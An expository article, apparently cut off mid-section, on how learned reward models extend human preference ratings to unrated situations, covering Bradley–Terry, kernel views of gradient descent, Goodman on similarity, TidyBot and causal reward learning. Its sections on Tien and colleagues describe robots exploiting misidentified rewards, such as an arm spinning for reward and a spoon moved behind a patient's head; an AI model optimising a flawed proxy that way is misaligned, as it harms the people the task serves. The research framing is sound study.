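# Which Kind of Similarity Should Guide Learned Preferences in New Situations

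## How a rating is carried to a situation nobody has rated

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system works out what people want from their ratings, choices or comparisons. Developers use it to shape chatbot replies, the movements of assistive robots and the lists that recommender systems show to customers. The people who supply the ratings see only a small fraction of the situations the system will later face. In an *unrated situation*, one for which it has no human rating, choice or instruction, the system must use ratings of other situations to predict what a person would prefer. This prediction is called *preference extrapolation*.

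To apply ratings to a situation nobody has rated, a system needs a way to judge which situations are alike. A *similarity measure* does this by assigning a distance to every pair of situations, which determines how strongly a rating of one counts for the other. Two situations can be close because they look or read alike, because they share the features that made the person give the rating, or because they lead to the same outcome. These grounds agree so often that the choice between them is easy to miss, but when they disagree, the same ratings can lead a system to opposite actions depending on which one it uses.

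### From comparisons to a reward model

Most people find it easier to pick the better of two things than to put a reliable number on either, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* Systems therefore tend to learn from comparisons, and the usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to a 1929 paper by Zermelo and a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. Every item gets a score r, and the probability that a person prefers A to B is

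P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

In its older uses, such as ranking tennis players, the model keeps a separate score for each item, so it cannot estimate a score for a newcomer who has played nobody. A *reward model* removes that limit by replacing the list of scores with a learned function, which takes in a description of some behaviour and returns a number for how much people will probably like it. For a chatbot, the input is a prompt and a reply. For a robot, it is a whole movement, whose score is the sum of the scores of its successive moments. Training adjusts the function to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible under the formula. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory,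 warns against reading much into the raw number. It treats a reward model as a proxy built from comparisons and recommends judging it by how well it predicts comparisons held back from training.

A reward model is a function that returns a value for any input, so it also scores replies and movements that nobody has compared. People build reward models for this purpose, but these scores depend on something besides the ratings.

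### Why the ratings leave new cases open

Some of the ambiguity in these scores is harmless, because adding the same constant to every score changes no gap between them and therefore no prediction. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) shows formally that in general no single reward function fits preference data best, but that fixing the score of one reference action can make the best fit unique. Fixing that score settles only the constant and does not make up for comparisons that nobody made.

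If a situation appears in none of the comparisons, a reward model's score for it can be changed to any number without affecting how well the model fits the ratings, because the formula for the fit doesn't use that score. Infinitely many reward models therefore fit any finite set of ratings equally well, and some score the new situation high while others score it low. More data of the same kind does not by itself determine that score. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the best-fitting model recovers preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry pattern, but their guarantee covers only the pairs compared in the data.

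Real reward models score situations by their features, so a rating of one situation affects the scores of others that share its features. This still leaves the problem of how to score situations nobody has rated, as a small example shows. Suppose a household assistant has two ratings from its user. The user approved when it "asks me for my free times and books the dentist", and disapproved when it "reads my diary aloud to a guest". The reward model uses just three features: whether something that looks like the diary lies open, whether the assistant has used private writing without permission, and whether a task got done. An open diary or a breach of privacy lowers the score, and a finished task raises it.

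The two rated cases differ in all three features, so the score gap between them is the sum of the three weights, and the ratings constrain only that sum. A model that puts 3 points on any one feature, whether the open diary, privacy or the finished task, gives a 95% probability to the choice the user made. Suppose the assistant now "opens my diary unasked and books the dentist". The models that weight the open diary or privacy score this as badly as reading the diary to a guest, while the model that weights the finished task scores it as highly as the approved booking. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a robotics paper that scores behaviour with weighted features of this kind, describes such features as underspecified by the human's teaching.

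The same thing happens at scale. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained a reward model for a simulated robot that feeds a patient with a spoon. They generated the 52,326 training comparisons from a known true reward so that they could check the result. Nearly all the recorded movements approached the mouth from the front. On those movements, the distance from spoon to mouth almost equals the *signed* distance, which keeps falling once the spoon has passed the mouth. The model relied on the signed distance. It predicted 97.6% of held-out comparisons correctly, but a robot optimising it moved the spoon towards the patient's head and even behind it. That robot succeeded in 60% of trials, against 99% for a robot trained on the true reward. Yet the learned reward scored the worse robot more than twice as high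 as the better one.

Held-out accuracy did not reveal the problem because the held-out comparisons came from the same kind of movement as the training ones. Optimisation then produced a *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those in which it is used. *GIFT* (2026), a paper on robots in new settings, says that under such a shift a learned reward may assign "arbitrary or misleading values" to states that training did not cover.

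### What fills the gap

"Arbitrary" is a little too strong, because a trained model doesn't score new cases at random. Two studies of language models suggest what determines the score.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five copies of the same language model that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the sample of text. They then turned each copy into five reward models, using the same preference data. On familiar material, the 25 models were hard to tell apart. For summaries of Reddit posts, the accuracies of the largest models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when the models chose the best of 16 new outputs, two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed on the winner more than half the time, at every model size. Models from other pretraining runs also scored the chosen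 outputs markedly lower than the model that chose them did. Near-ties between good answers must account for some of the disagreements, but they would not explain this gap in scores.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes a starker case, in which one developer built two reward models with the same preference data, one on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. Given the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest and the Llama-based model scored variants of "Freedom" highest. When the researchers trained their own pairs under identical conditions, the gap between the two families narrowed early in training and then levelled off. Bringing the two close together took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and a Qwen-based model still differed from both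 after 100,000. So ratings can override what a model starts with, but many are needed. The researchers tested only two dimensions of value, agency (words such as "freedom" and "success") and communion (words such as "love" and "family").

A theoretical result suggests why the starting point reaches so far. Some older methods extrapolate by open comparison. In a kernel method, as *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) explains, the program computes how similar a new input is to every training example and uses those similarities to weight the known answers. A neural network seems to do nothing of the sort, since it keeps its parameters and discards the examples. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, showed that the difference is smaller than it looks. Gradient descent is the standard training procedure, which changes the parameters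 step by step to reduce error. If the steps are very small, the finished model's output for a new input x is

output(x) = b(x) + Σ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

Here b(x) is the output before training, the sum runs over the training examples xᵢ, and aᵢ reflects how strongly the error on each example drove the parameter changes. K is the similarity between x and xᵢ, which is large when, over the course of training, the parameter changes that would raise the output for x would also raise it for xᵢ. The derivation also applies to a reward model if each compared pair counts as a single example.

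Domingos admits that this is not an ordinary kernel machine, because aᵢ varies with the new input. The formula is also exact only in the limit of tiny steps. *Second-Order Path Kernel Interpolation Formulas in Machine Learning* (2026) derives a correction that depends on curvature, for ordinary gradient descent and for the noisier variants used in practice. Even with these qualifications, the prediction still depends on a comparison with past examples. But nobody writes K down, so a developer gets a similarity measure without choosing one, and it need not match any likeness that a person would recognise. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) stresses that K depends on the model's gradients and not on the closeness of the inputs, so two situations that look alike may count as far apart. In a reward model built on a language model, those gradients depend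 on what the model retains from pretraining, which fits the pattern that Eisenstein and Christian and their colleagues found.

### Similar in what respect?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in 1972 that there is no plain fact about which situations are similar, which would leave a system without a correct measure to use. "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (in French, Goodman (2020), *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance*) holds that "similar" conveys nothing until one adds in what respect.

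Goodman's central argument starts by supposing that things are similar to the extent that they share properties, and treats a property as the set of things that have it. In a world of n things, any two of them belong together to exactly 2ⁿ⁻² sets, because each of the remaining n − 2 things can be in or out. Every pair therefore shares the same number of properties, so two diaries are no more similar than a diary and a dentist. Some pairs can be more similar than others only if some properties matter more, and which ones do depends on who is comparing and why. At an airport check-in desk, a bystander may group suitcases by colour and shape, while the pilot cares about weight and the owner about destination. Goodman also imagines three glasses. Two hold colourless liquids that look alike, but one is water and the other is hydrochloric acid. The third holds water coloured bright red with vegetable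 dye. Someone thirsty would group the red drink with the water.

He applied this to prediction as well. Even when measurements fall on a straight line, the next point can lie anywhere, because some curve passes through all the old points and the new one. The future will certainly resemble the past in some way, but the measurements don't determine which. The spoon-feeding robot is an example of a system that follows the wrong curve.

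*Respects for Similarity* (Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, 1993) quotes Goodman's criticism that "is similar to" works as "little more than a blank to be filled", but defends the concept by arguing that people fill the blank in systematic ways. Participants judged a snake and a raccoon much more alike once the experimenter had mentioned pets. Beginners in physics sort problems by surface features, while experts sort them by the underlying principle. This answers Goodman for human judgement, because a person comparing two things has a purpose that narrows down the respects in which they are compared. It helps less with a reward model, because there the architecture, the pretraining and whichever comparisons the developers happened to collect narrow the respects, and nothing guarantees that these pick out the one the rater had in mind.

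### Three ways to fill the blank

Three answers to "in what respect?" matter most for learned preferences.

*Perceptual similarity* is closeness in appearance or wording. It can be measured with a general-purpose *embedding*, which represents an object, text or behaviour as a list of numbers so that a program can compute distances between items. *Causal similarity* means that the situations share the features that made the person give the rating. *Outcome-based similarity* means that the situations or actions lead to similar results.

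The diary example separates them if we add a second unrated case. In case X, described above, the assistant "opens my diary unasked and books the dentist". In case Y, it "opens a recipe notebook that looks like the diary" and finds the recipe it was looking for. A simple way to extrapolate is to take a weighted average of the two existing ratings, +1 for the dentist booking and −1 for the reading aloud, with each weighted by exp(−distance). The exponential has a precedent in psychology. *Unifying Principles of Generalization* (Wu, Meder and Schulz, 2025) reviews Roger Shepard's "universal law", under which the tendency to carry a response from one stimulus to another falls off exponentially with the psychological distance between them.

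Say that a near case lies at distance 1 and a far one at distance 3. The weights are then exp(−1) = 0.368 and exp(−3) = 0.050. A new case near the approved action gets

(0.368 × 1 + 0.050 × (−1)) / (0.368 + 0.050) = +0.76

and a new case near the disapproved action gets −0.76. The size of the number depends on the distances chosen, and since only their difference counts, a situation far from every rating could come out just as confident. The sign depends entirely on which rated case is the near one.

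| Similarity measure | X: opens the diary unasked, books the dentist | Y: opens the recipe notebook |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual | no (−0.76) | no (−0.76) |
| Causal | no (−0.76) | yes (+0.76) |
| Outcome-based (task done or not) | yes (+0.76) | yes (+0.76) |

The perceptual row defines appearance as what a camera would record. In both new cases, it would show the assistant with what seems to be the diary open, as it was when the guest was listening. (A measure based on wording might place X nearer the approved case, since both descriptions mention the dentist, so "appearance" doesn't fully specify which similarity to measure.) The causal row is based on the assumption that the user objected to the use of private writing without permission. Only X repeats that offence. The outcome row counts only whether a task got done, and a booked appointment and a found recipe both qualify. Counting the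 user's loss of privacy as an outcome too could reverse the answer for X.

Most diary owners would probably agree with the causal row, but it has an unfair advantage because the example gives the user's reason. A real system would have only the two ratings, which fit all three rows equally well.

A designer might prefer to skip distances and give the assistant a rule, such as "never open private writing without asking". Psychologists have long argued over whether people generalise by rules or by similarity to remembered cases, and Wu and colleagues lay out what each does well. A rule applies at once to cases unlike any seen before, so this one covers a locked phone as firmly as a diary. Rules can also be combined. But the space of candidate rules is endless, which makes the right one hard to learn, and rules handle exceptions badly, such as when the user has collapsed and the diary holds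 the doctor's number. Similarity is easy to compute and can accommodate odd cases, but, as Goodman complained, its basis can be arbitrary. The dominant psychological models now combine the two. In one of them, the learner spreads its belief over many possible rules, and its uncertainty about which is right produces the smooth decline in generalisation with distance that Shepard described. The diary example shows a small version of this overlap. Putting all the weight on one feature of the reward model amounts to a rule, and the three rules obtained that way give the same answers for X and Y as the three rows of the table. Someone writing a rule therefore still has to choose the respect in which situations count as similar, by deciding which feature the rule mentions.

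## Perceptual similarity: going by how situations look or read

Appearance is the only one of the three grounds for comparing situations that is available before a system has learned anything about its user. The system already has a camera image or written description of the situation, whereas causal similarity requires the reason behind a rating and outcome-based similarity requires a forecast of what an action will lead to. Developers can also use an existing general-purpose embedding to compute distances between objects that their users have never rated.

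Appearance is also a good guide much of the time. Shepard and Kannappan, in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, start from the idea that objects belong to kinds whose members share hidden properties. An animal that has eaten a poisonous berry can't inspect the genes of the next one, but berries of one species tend to look alike and to be poisonous alike. Household goods follow a similar pattern because manufacturers give things with the same use similar shapes. In a kitchen the robot has already seen, an object that looks like the other mugs almost certainly belongs with them. The recipe notebook that looks like a diary is an exception, but a defender of this view can fairly reply that such exceptions are rare in familiar surroundings. Any other method has to perform enough better to justify the extra information it needs.

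### How generalisation falls off with distance

Psychology lends this view some support through Shepard's law of 1987, the source of the exponential weights in the diary example. *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains* (2017) writes it as

s(x, y) = exp(−d(x, y))

Here s is the probability that something found to be true of x also holds for y, and d is the distance between them in a "psychological space". To build this space, researchers record how often people confuse two stimuli, or ask people how similar the stimuli are. They then use multidimensional scaling to arrange the stimuli as points, so that pairs people often confuse or rate as similar lie close together.

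Shepard also explained why the curve should have this shape. Suppose a learner finds that one object is edible and assumes that edible objects fill some region of the space, whose size and position are unknown. In one dimension, a region of length L that contains the known object also contains a new object at distance d in a fraction 1 − d/L of its possible positions. A region of length 4 covers the new object 75% of the time at distance 1 and 25% at distance 3. For length 2, the figures are 50% and zero. The learner doesn't know the length, so it has to average over many. Only the long regions contribute far from the known object, so the average drops steeply at first and then flattens out. Shepard and Kannappan report that almost any reasonable assumption about sizes gives a nearly exponential curve, and that the assumption that presupposes least gives an exactly exponential one.

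The early evidence came from simple stimuli such as colours, circles and speech sounds. Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2023), in *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*, tested the law on 120 photographs each of animals, fruits and vegetables. They took existing ratings of how similar two pictures were and asked 2,406 new participants about an invented property, for example how likely the animal on the right was to have "enzyme X132" if the one on the left had it. Across 605,019 similarity and property judgments, an exponential curve fit better than a straight line for every category, and a much more flexible curve fit no better than the exponential.

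This is good evidence about the shape of the decline, but the law doesn't specify which space to measure distance in, and a robot designer needs to know that too. Shepard and Kannappan treat the two as separate problems and attribute the mapping from physical inputs to psychological space mostly to natural selection, which did not shape a downloaded embedding. Marjieh and colleagues also derived each space from the same judgments they used to test the curve. That is a fair test of the curve, but it doesn't show that distances from another source are reliable.

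The results with photographs also show that people don't extend every property according to overall resemblance. The similarity ratings and the enzyme ratings correlated at .71 for animals, .55 for fruits and only .36 for vegetables. Noise accounts for part of that drop, since random halves of the vegetable enzyme ratings correlated with each other at just .19. But the enzyme was chosen so that participants had no specialist knowledge to use, whereas a person's preferences usually have reasons. *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization*, a theoretical paper, limits the law further. It takes the core of the law to be about how often people confuse two stimuli, and treats inference from past cases to future ones as a separate and much harder problem. Working out where someone wants a new shirt requires that kind of inference.

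### Nearest-neighbour prediction, step by step

The simplest way to act on perceptual similarity is to find the most similar rated case and copy its answer. Wu, Antonova and colleagues (2023), in *TidyBot*, a paper on a robot that tidies rooms, give a convenient example. A user has put a yellow shirt and white socks in the drawer, and a dark purple shirt and a black shirt in the closet. The robot now has to put away some black socks. Nearest-neighbour prediction takes four steps:

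1. An encoder, which is a trained neural network, turns the name or photograph of each object already placed into a list of numbers.
2. The same encoder does this for the black socks.
3. The program compares the new list with each of the old ones, usually by *cosine similarity*. This treats each list as an arrow and takes the cosine of the angle between two arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. (These values can be partly arbitrary, a problem that the section on recommender systems takes up.)
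4. The program picks the object with the highest similarity and chooses the same place for the socks.

Real embeddings use hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show how this can go wrong. Let the first number be 2 for socks and −2 for shirts, and the second 1 for dark and −1 for light. Black socks are then (2, 1), white socks (2, −1), the two dark shirts (−2, 1) and the yellow shirt (−2, −1). The similarity of the black socks to the white socks is

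(2 × 2 + 1 × (−1)) / (√5 × √5) = 0.6

The dark shirts score −0.6 and the yellow shirt −1, so the black socks go in the drawer. But the user seems to sort by shade, which would put the socks in the closet. If the encoder had used a weight of 2 for shade and 1 for type of garment, the dark shirts would have scored 0.6 and the white socks −0.6, and the black socks would have gone in the closet. The user's four placements supply the answers to copy but don't affect the weights, because whoever trained the encoder had already decided what counts as similar.

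Shepard's exponential makes no difference here either, because the nearest neighbour is the same for every curve that falls with distance. The curve's shape matters only when a program averages several ratings, as in the diary example.

### TidyBot's comparison of embeddings and rules

TidyBot's language model is long out of date, but the paper is still useful because it tested similarity and written rules on the same examples. Wu and colleagues created 96 scenarios, 24 for each of four types of room. Each scenario had two to five places to put things, such as shelves or drawers. Each place came with two example placements and two new objects that belonged there, which made 672 test placements. The scenarios were all text, so the embeddings compared the names of objects, not pictures of them. "Perceptual" similarity here therefore means closeness in wording, plus whatever an encoder has learned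 about how objects look.

Three of the methods were forms of nearest-neighbour prediction. One measured the shortest path between two words in WordNet, a hand-built dictionary that arranges words in a tree of categories. Another used RoBERTa, a text encoder, and the third used CLIP, an encoder trained to match images with text. The other two methods gave the example placements to a variant of GPT-3. One had it place the new objects directly, and the other had it first summarise the examples as a general rule and then apply that rule.

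| Method | All scenarios | Category | Attribute | Function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet distance | 67.5% | 69.1% | 59.8% | 61.4% |
| RoBERTa embeddings | 77.8% | 78.6% | 75.5% | 71.8% |
| Language model, examples only | 78.5% | 80.1% | 72.7% | 75.7% |
| CLIP embeddings | 83.7% | 84.6% | 79.8% | 85.5% |
| Language model, summary first | 91.2% | 91.0% | 85.6% | 93.9% |

The last three columns cover scenarios in which the user sorts by general category (such as clothes and toys), by attribute (such as material), or by function (such as winter and summer clothes).

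The summary added almost 13 points for the same model with the same examples. In the case of the socks and shirts, the model wrote in its summary that light-coloured clothes go in the drawer and dark-coloured ones in the closet. It then put the black and navy socks in the closet and the beige shirt in the drawer. Without a summary it did the opposite with all three, just as it did when it saw no examples. The examples alone apparently did little to change its general default of putting socks in drawers. Such defaults are a poor guide to an individual's preferences, since the model placed only 45.6% of new objects correctly when it had no examples.

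Greater knowledge of the world can't explain the result, because the language model did worse than CLIP when it skipped the summary. Accuracy also depended on the quality of the summary. An older GPT-3 variant and Google's PaLM both reached only 75.7% with their own summaries, well below CLIP. The older GPT-3 variants often listed only the objects they had seen, which doesn't help with new ones. When people wrote the summaries and the language model applied them, accuracy rose to 97.5%. Most of the errors the model made at 91.2% accuracy therefore came from poor summaries rather than from misapplying good ones.

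The breakdown only partly supports the expectation that embeddings fail mainly where users sort by something other than category. They might do so because, as Wu and colleagues suggest, text embeddings may not encode the attributes a particular user cares about. WordNet does lose about 9 points when attributes matter, as expected of a tree of categories. But CLIP did slightly better on function than on category, and the summary method's lead over CLIP was fairly even, at 6.4 points for category, 5.8 for attribute and 8.4 for function. The columns also overlap heavily, because 86 of the 96 scenarios involve categories in some way.

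Accuracy scores may not show how bad some of the mistakes are. In a further study, 40 people saw a user's example placements and two arrangements of the new objects, one from the summary method and one from CLIP, without knowing which was which. Over 960 judgments, they preferred the summary method's arrangement 46.9% of the time and CLIP's 19.1%, and rated the two equal in the rest. Where the user sorted by function, they preferred the summary method's 60.0% of the time and CLIP's 11.2%, even though CLIP's accuracy on those scenarios was fairly high. Wu and colleagues explain that CLIP usually groups objects by kind, so it may store dress pants with sweatpants for someone who separates formal clothes from casual ones. Accuracy is calculated as if all misplaced objects were equally bad, but the participants evidently didn't judge them that way. The participants all came from the researchers'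 own institutions and were judging an imaginary user's wishes, so the study is weaker evidence of how people would feel in their own homes.

### Rival to similarity, or a choice of respect?

The rules in these results still depend on perceptual similarity. A rule about light-coloured clothes can't be applied to a beige shirt until beige has been classified as light or not. On the physical robot, CLIP did this kind of classification by computing the cosine similarity between a photograph of the object and each category named in the summary. It picked the right category for 95.5% of the objects. When it had to choose among the names of all the objects in the tests, it was right for only 52.3%, partly because there were many more options. The robot as a whole put away 85.0% of objects correctly. The rule determined which features mattered, and CLIP used perceptual similarity to compare objects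 on those features. As in the diary example, the rule amounts to a choice of weights, and the rule about light-coloured clothes gives the type of garment a weight of zero.

A rule can express some preferences that a change of weights can't. Suppose a user sorts shirts by shade and trousers by length, which is easy to state in a sentence. Shade should then count more than length for a new shirt and less than length for a new pair of trousers, so with only a few examples no single set of weights works for both.

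An inferred rule is still a guess about which respect matters. The four placements in the sock example also fit a rule that puts dark shirts in the closet and everything else in the drawer. Under that rule, the black socks belong in the drawer, as the nearest-neighbour method predicted. Psychologists choose between rules that fit equally well using the *size principle*. As Wu, Meder and Schulz describe it, a learner should favour narrower hypotheses if the examples were deliberately picked from a category, because examples from a broad category would be unlikely to all fall in one small part of it. Generalisation therefore narrows as similar examples accumulate, an effect that nearest-neighbour prediction cannot reproduce.

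The principle doesn't justify TidyBot's answer, though. Suppose a wardrobe has equal numbers of light shirts, dark shirts, light socks and dark socks, and the user picks two examples at random for each place. If the closet holds all dark clothes, the chance that both closet examples are shirts is 1/4. If it holds only dark shirts, that chance is 1. The drawer examples favour sorting by shade, with a probability of 1/4 under that rule and 1/9 under the "dark shirts" rule. The products are 1/16 for sorting by shade and 1/9 for "dark shirts", so the examples together slightly favour the rule that TidyBot did not choose. A preference for simple rules could easily outweigh a ratio of 16 to 9, and most people would probably settle on shade, but the preference for simplicity comes from the learner rather than from the user's examples.

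### Newer embeddings and newer robots

Since 2025, several groups have built embeddings that take the respect in which items are compared as an input. *Highlighting What Matters* (2025) argues that a general image embedding has limited room and may discard details that a particular query needs, and shows that naming the attribute in a prompt improves image search. In *Omni-Attribute* (2025), the same animal photographs form different clusters depending on whether the prompt mentions colour, species or background. *CIM-Embed* (2026) uses the same idea to sort products by instructions that name attributes such as colour and material. The method in *Controlling Embedding Spaces with Text-Conditioned Transformations* (2026) comes closest to the change of weights in the sock example. A small network takes the name of an attribute, such as "color" or "style", and outputs a single transformation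 of the whole space that makes distances reflect that attribute.

These tools remove one objection to embeddings, that embeddings fix in advance the respect in which things are compared. But a person or a language model still has to name the respect the user has in mind. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (Wang, Nitzan and colleagues, 2026) found that even the strongest vision-language models often judge similarity in a named respect differently from people. Some robots still go by the wrong respect. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) reports that π0.5, a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and instructions, often goes for the wrong object when its training did not include the right one, particularly if the two share a colour.

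Tests on household robots have become harder. For *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025) hired 72 people online to arrange household objects in settings such as a pantry, a fridge or a bathroom cabinet. Each person arranged six sets of objects in one setting. The researchers gave each method up to five of a person's arrangements and tested how well it completed the sixth. TidyBot's approach, now running on GPT-4, chose the user's exact shelf for 44% of objects, less than half its score on its own benchmark. The best method reached 59%. It also used a language model, but it drew on all five arrangements and on what was already on the shelves, and it recorded several acceptable places for the same kind of object.

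TidyBot's approach was at a disadvantage here because it takes only one example arrangement. But the drop also reflects how inconsistent real people are. When Ramachandruni and Chernova compared fridges, each real user's arrangements resembled one another less than those generated from written rules did. The score is also strict, since it counts only the shelf the user chose as correct, while the 108 people who later rated the results tolerated most variations. Methods closer to plain similarity did worse on the same score. One that represents objects with pretrained embeddings and uses only the current shelves reached 31% in unfamiliar types of setting, and one that relies on similarity between pairs of objects reached 28%.

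A different kind of embedding has since matched the language model on this test. *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (Collin and Ayub, 2026) trains a small model from scratch for each user, which gives every object and shelf a list of 32 numbers. Training adjusts the numbers until they predict where that user put things, so objects the user stores together end up with similar numbers. The model scored 59%, level with the best language-model method. Sending the 23% of objects with the least certain predictions to the language model raised the score to 61%. The language-model method used an early version of GPT-4, so a current model might well score higher.

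The result supports using similarity, but not basing it on appearance. The personal embedding ignores how objects look and what their names mean, so it has no information about objects missing from the user's history. A general-purpose embedding still has the advantage for those objects. Collin and Ayub also built a synthetic test of whole rooms, in which the personal embedding found the right place for only 17% of the objects that needed one, compared with 30% for a language model. The simulated users followed unusual habits, such as keeping everything within easy reach, and another language model generated their arrangements, so neither figure is strong evidence about real homes.

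Other recent work tries to infer from the scene which kind of similarity matters. In *OMAR*, Kreis, Menon and colleagues (2026) built a robot that describes every item on a shelf by its contents, packaging, edibility and orientation. A language model then infers which of these attributes the existing arrangement follows and ranks places for the new item. A bottle of detergent might go beside the olive oil on a shelf sorted by packaging, but far from it on one sorted by edibility. The robot placed objects more coherently than methods that used geometry alone or a single camera view. Its approach depends on the shelf having an order that such attributes can capture.

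Many households have habits that differ from general expectations. In *User-Centric Object Navigation*, Wang, Zhu and Dong (2026) collected about 22,600 placement habits covering 489 kinds of object, and found that leading methods for locating objects did substantially worse when objects were placed according to those habits. Giving the methods information about the habits consistently improved their results. Collin and Ayub mention people who keep things in view because they would otherwise forget them. They might leave vitamins next to a phone charger, even though the two don't look alike or have similar names.

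## Causal similarity: going by the reasons behind a rating

On the causal view, a rating should carry over only where the features that produced it are present, so the diary owner's objection would extend to a locked phone but not to the recipe notebook. Similarly, someone might keep vitamins beside a phone charger as a reminder to take them. A camera can't record that reason, but a system that knew it could also find a place for a library book due back on Friday, even though the book doesn't resemble the vitamins or the charger.

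Someone therefore has to find out which features led to the rating. Robotics researchers took up this problem after seeing how reward models behave without that information.

### Accurate reward models and failed robots

Tien and colleagues tested several robots, including the spoon-feeding robot described earlier, a simulated arm that had to reach a target, and a robot that had to scratch an itch on a patient's arm. The reward models for these three robots all learned from the same number of comparisons.

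| Task | Held-out comparisons predicted correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

A robot arm meant to reach for a target folded itself up and spun instead. Its true reward depended only on its distance to the target and the effort of moving, but fast rotation was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data. Rotation speed was a *spurious feature*, one that is correlated with high ratings in the training data but does not cause them. The reward model gave it a small positive weight. This did little harm at ordinary speeds, but the robot could get a large learned reward by spinning far faster than anything in the training data.

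The feeding error, in which signed distance replaced distance, was different because the distance from spoon to mouth did cause the ratings. The two measures are equal when the spoon is in front of the mouth, but when it is 10 cm behind, the distance is 10 and the signed distance is −10. Comparisons between two frontal approaches cannot distinguish the measures, so even a perfect held-out score would have been consistent with both.

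Tien and colleagues call it *reward misidentification* when a learned reward has low error on held-out comparisons but a robot that optimises it behaves badly. They tried several remedies. Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised feeding success from 5.7% to 60.3%, but scratching success only from zero to 1.3%. Deleting irrelevant inputs, such as joint angles, helped the reaching arm almost in proportion to the number deleted. It did not help feeding, where the misused feature was relevant. A penalty for straying from the training situations made the problem worse. In a preliminary test, 50 rounds of fresh comparisons that included the robot's own latest behaviour did not fix it.

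Hiding a cause of the ratings from the reward model did even more damage than surplus features. When the researchers hid the information about the food in a set of feeding runs, success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without seeing the food, so the information was needed to learn the reward but not to perform the task.

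The scratching robot failed even though it had all the relevant measurements. A scratch requires contact with the right spot, movement since the last contact and limited force, and each matters only in combination with the others. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added a ready-made signal for "scratched". A person could easily supply that kind of description, and Tien and colleagues suggest asking people, where possible, which features are causal.

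### Asking which features mattered

*Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) describes a program that learned rewards for a simulated car by asking users to make a comparison and then say which feature had mattered. In a laboratory study, asking both questions led to better learned rewards than asking for comparisons alone over the same number of rounds. The method assumes that a designer can explain the car's features to an ordinary user.

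Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, also infer preferences from what people leave out. If a user explains a choice by naming two features, they assume the others did not matter. They then create new comparisons by swapping the values of the unmentioned features between the two options and keeping the user's choice the same.

The diary example shows how much this can settle. Let L be the points lost for an open diary, P the points lost for using private writing without permission, and T the points gained for a finished task. As before, the two ratings constrain only the sum of the three. Now suppose the user adds "because it used my private writing without permission". Swapping the other two features gives three further comparisons, and the four gaps are

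- L + P + T, as the user rated it
- L + P − T, with the finished task swapped
- P + T − L, with the open diary swapped
- P − L − T, with both swapped

All four have to be positive, so P must be larger than the sum of L and T. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the fit for any given P is best when L and T are zero, because weight on either one improves the fit to two comparisons but worsens the fit to the other two by more. One sentence from the user ruled out the models that weight the open diary or the finished task. The assistant now scores case X (diary opened unasked, dentist booked) badly and case Y (recipe notebook) well, as in the causal row of the earlier table.

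Peng and colleagues tested the method on 36 people recruited online, who compared mushrooms with six features such as colour, smell and weight. Twelve only made comparisons, twelve also compared the mushrooms feature by feature, and twelve did both and described in words what mattered. The descriptions produced the most accurate reward models, especially when few features counted, and the people who gave them did not report significantly more frustration than those who only made comparisons. With groups this small, a modest difference in effort could easily have gone undetected. A more serious limit is that the researchers gave participants a scoring rule and taught them to apply it. The study therefore shows that people can report a reason they have just learned, which is easier than knowing why they dislike something in their own kitchen.

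### How ReCouPLe turns a sentence into a direction

The mushroom method needs a fixed list of features. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) presents ReCouPLe, a method that needs no such list and accepts reasons as ordinary sentences.

They introduce it with a robot that has to pick up a box large enough to store toys. Every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, and the person always prefers the movement that picks up the large red box. A reward model can fit these choices perfectly by favoring red. If it is later shown a large blue box and a small red one, it may choose the small one. The person could prevent this by adding "because it picks up the large box", if the model can use that explanation.

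ReCouPLe starts with a language encoder that stays fixed during training. The encoder turns the description of the task into a list of numbers θ and the reason into another list ψ. A second network, which does learn, turns each movement into a list φ of the same length. The movement's score is the dot product φ·θ, found by multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results. The method then splits φ into a part that points along the reason and a part at right angles to it:

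φ∥ = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ  and  φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

Here ‖ψ‖² is the dot product of ψ with itself. The first part is the projection of φ onto the direction of the reason. The score splits in the same way, into r∥ = φ∥·θ and r⊥ = φ⊥·θ.

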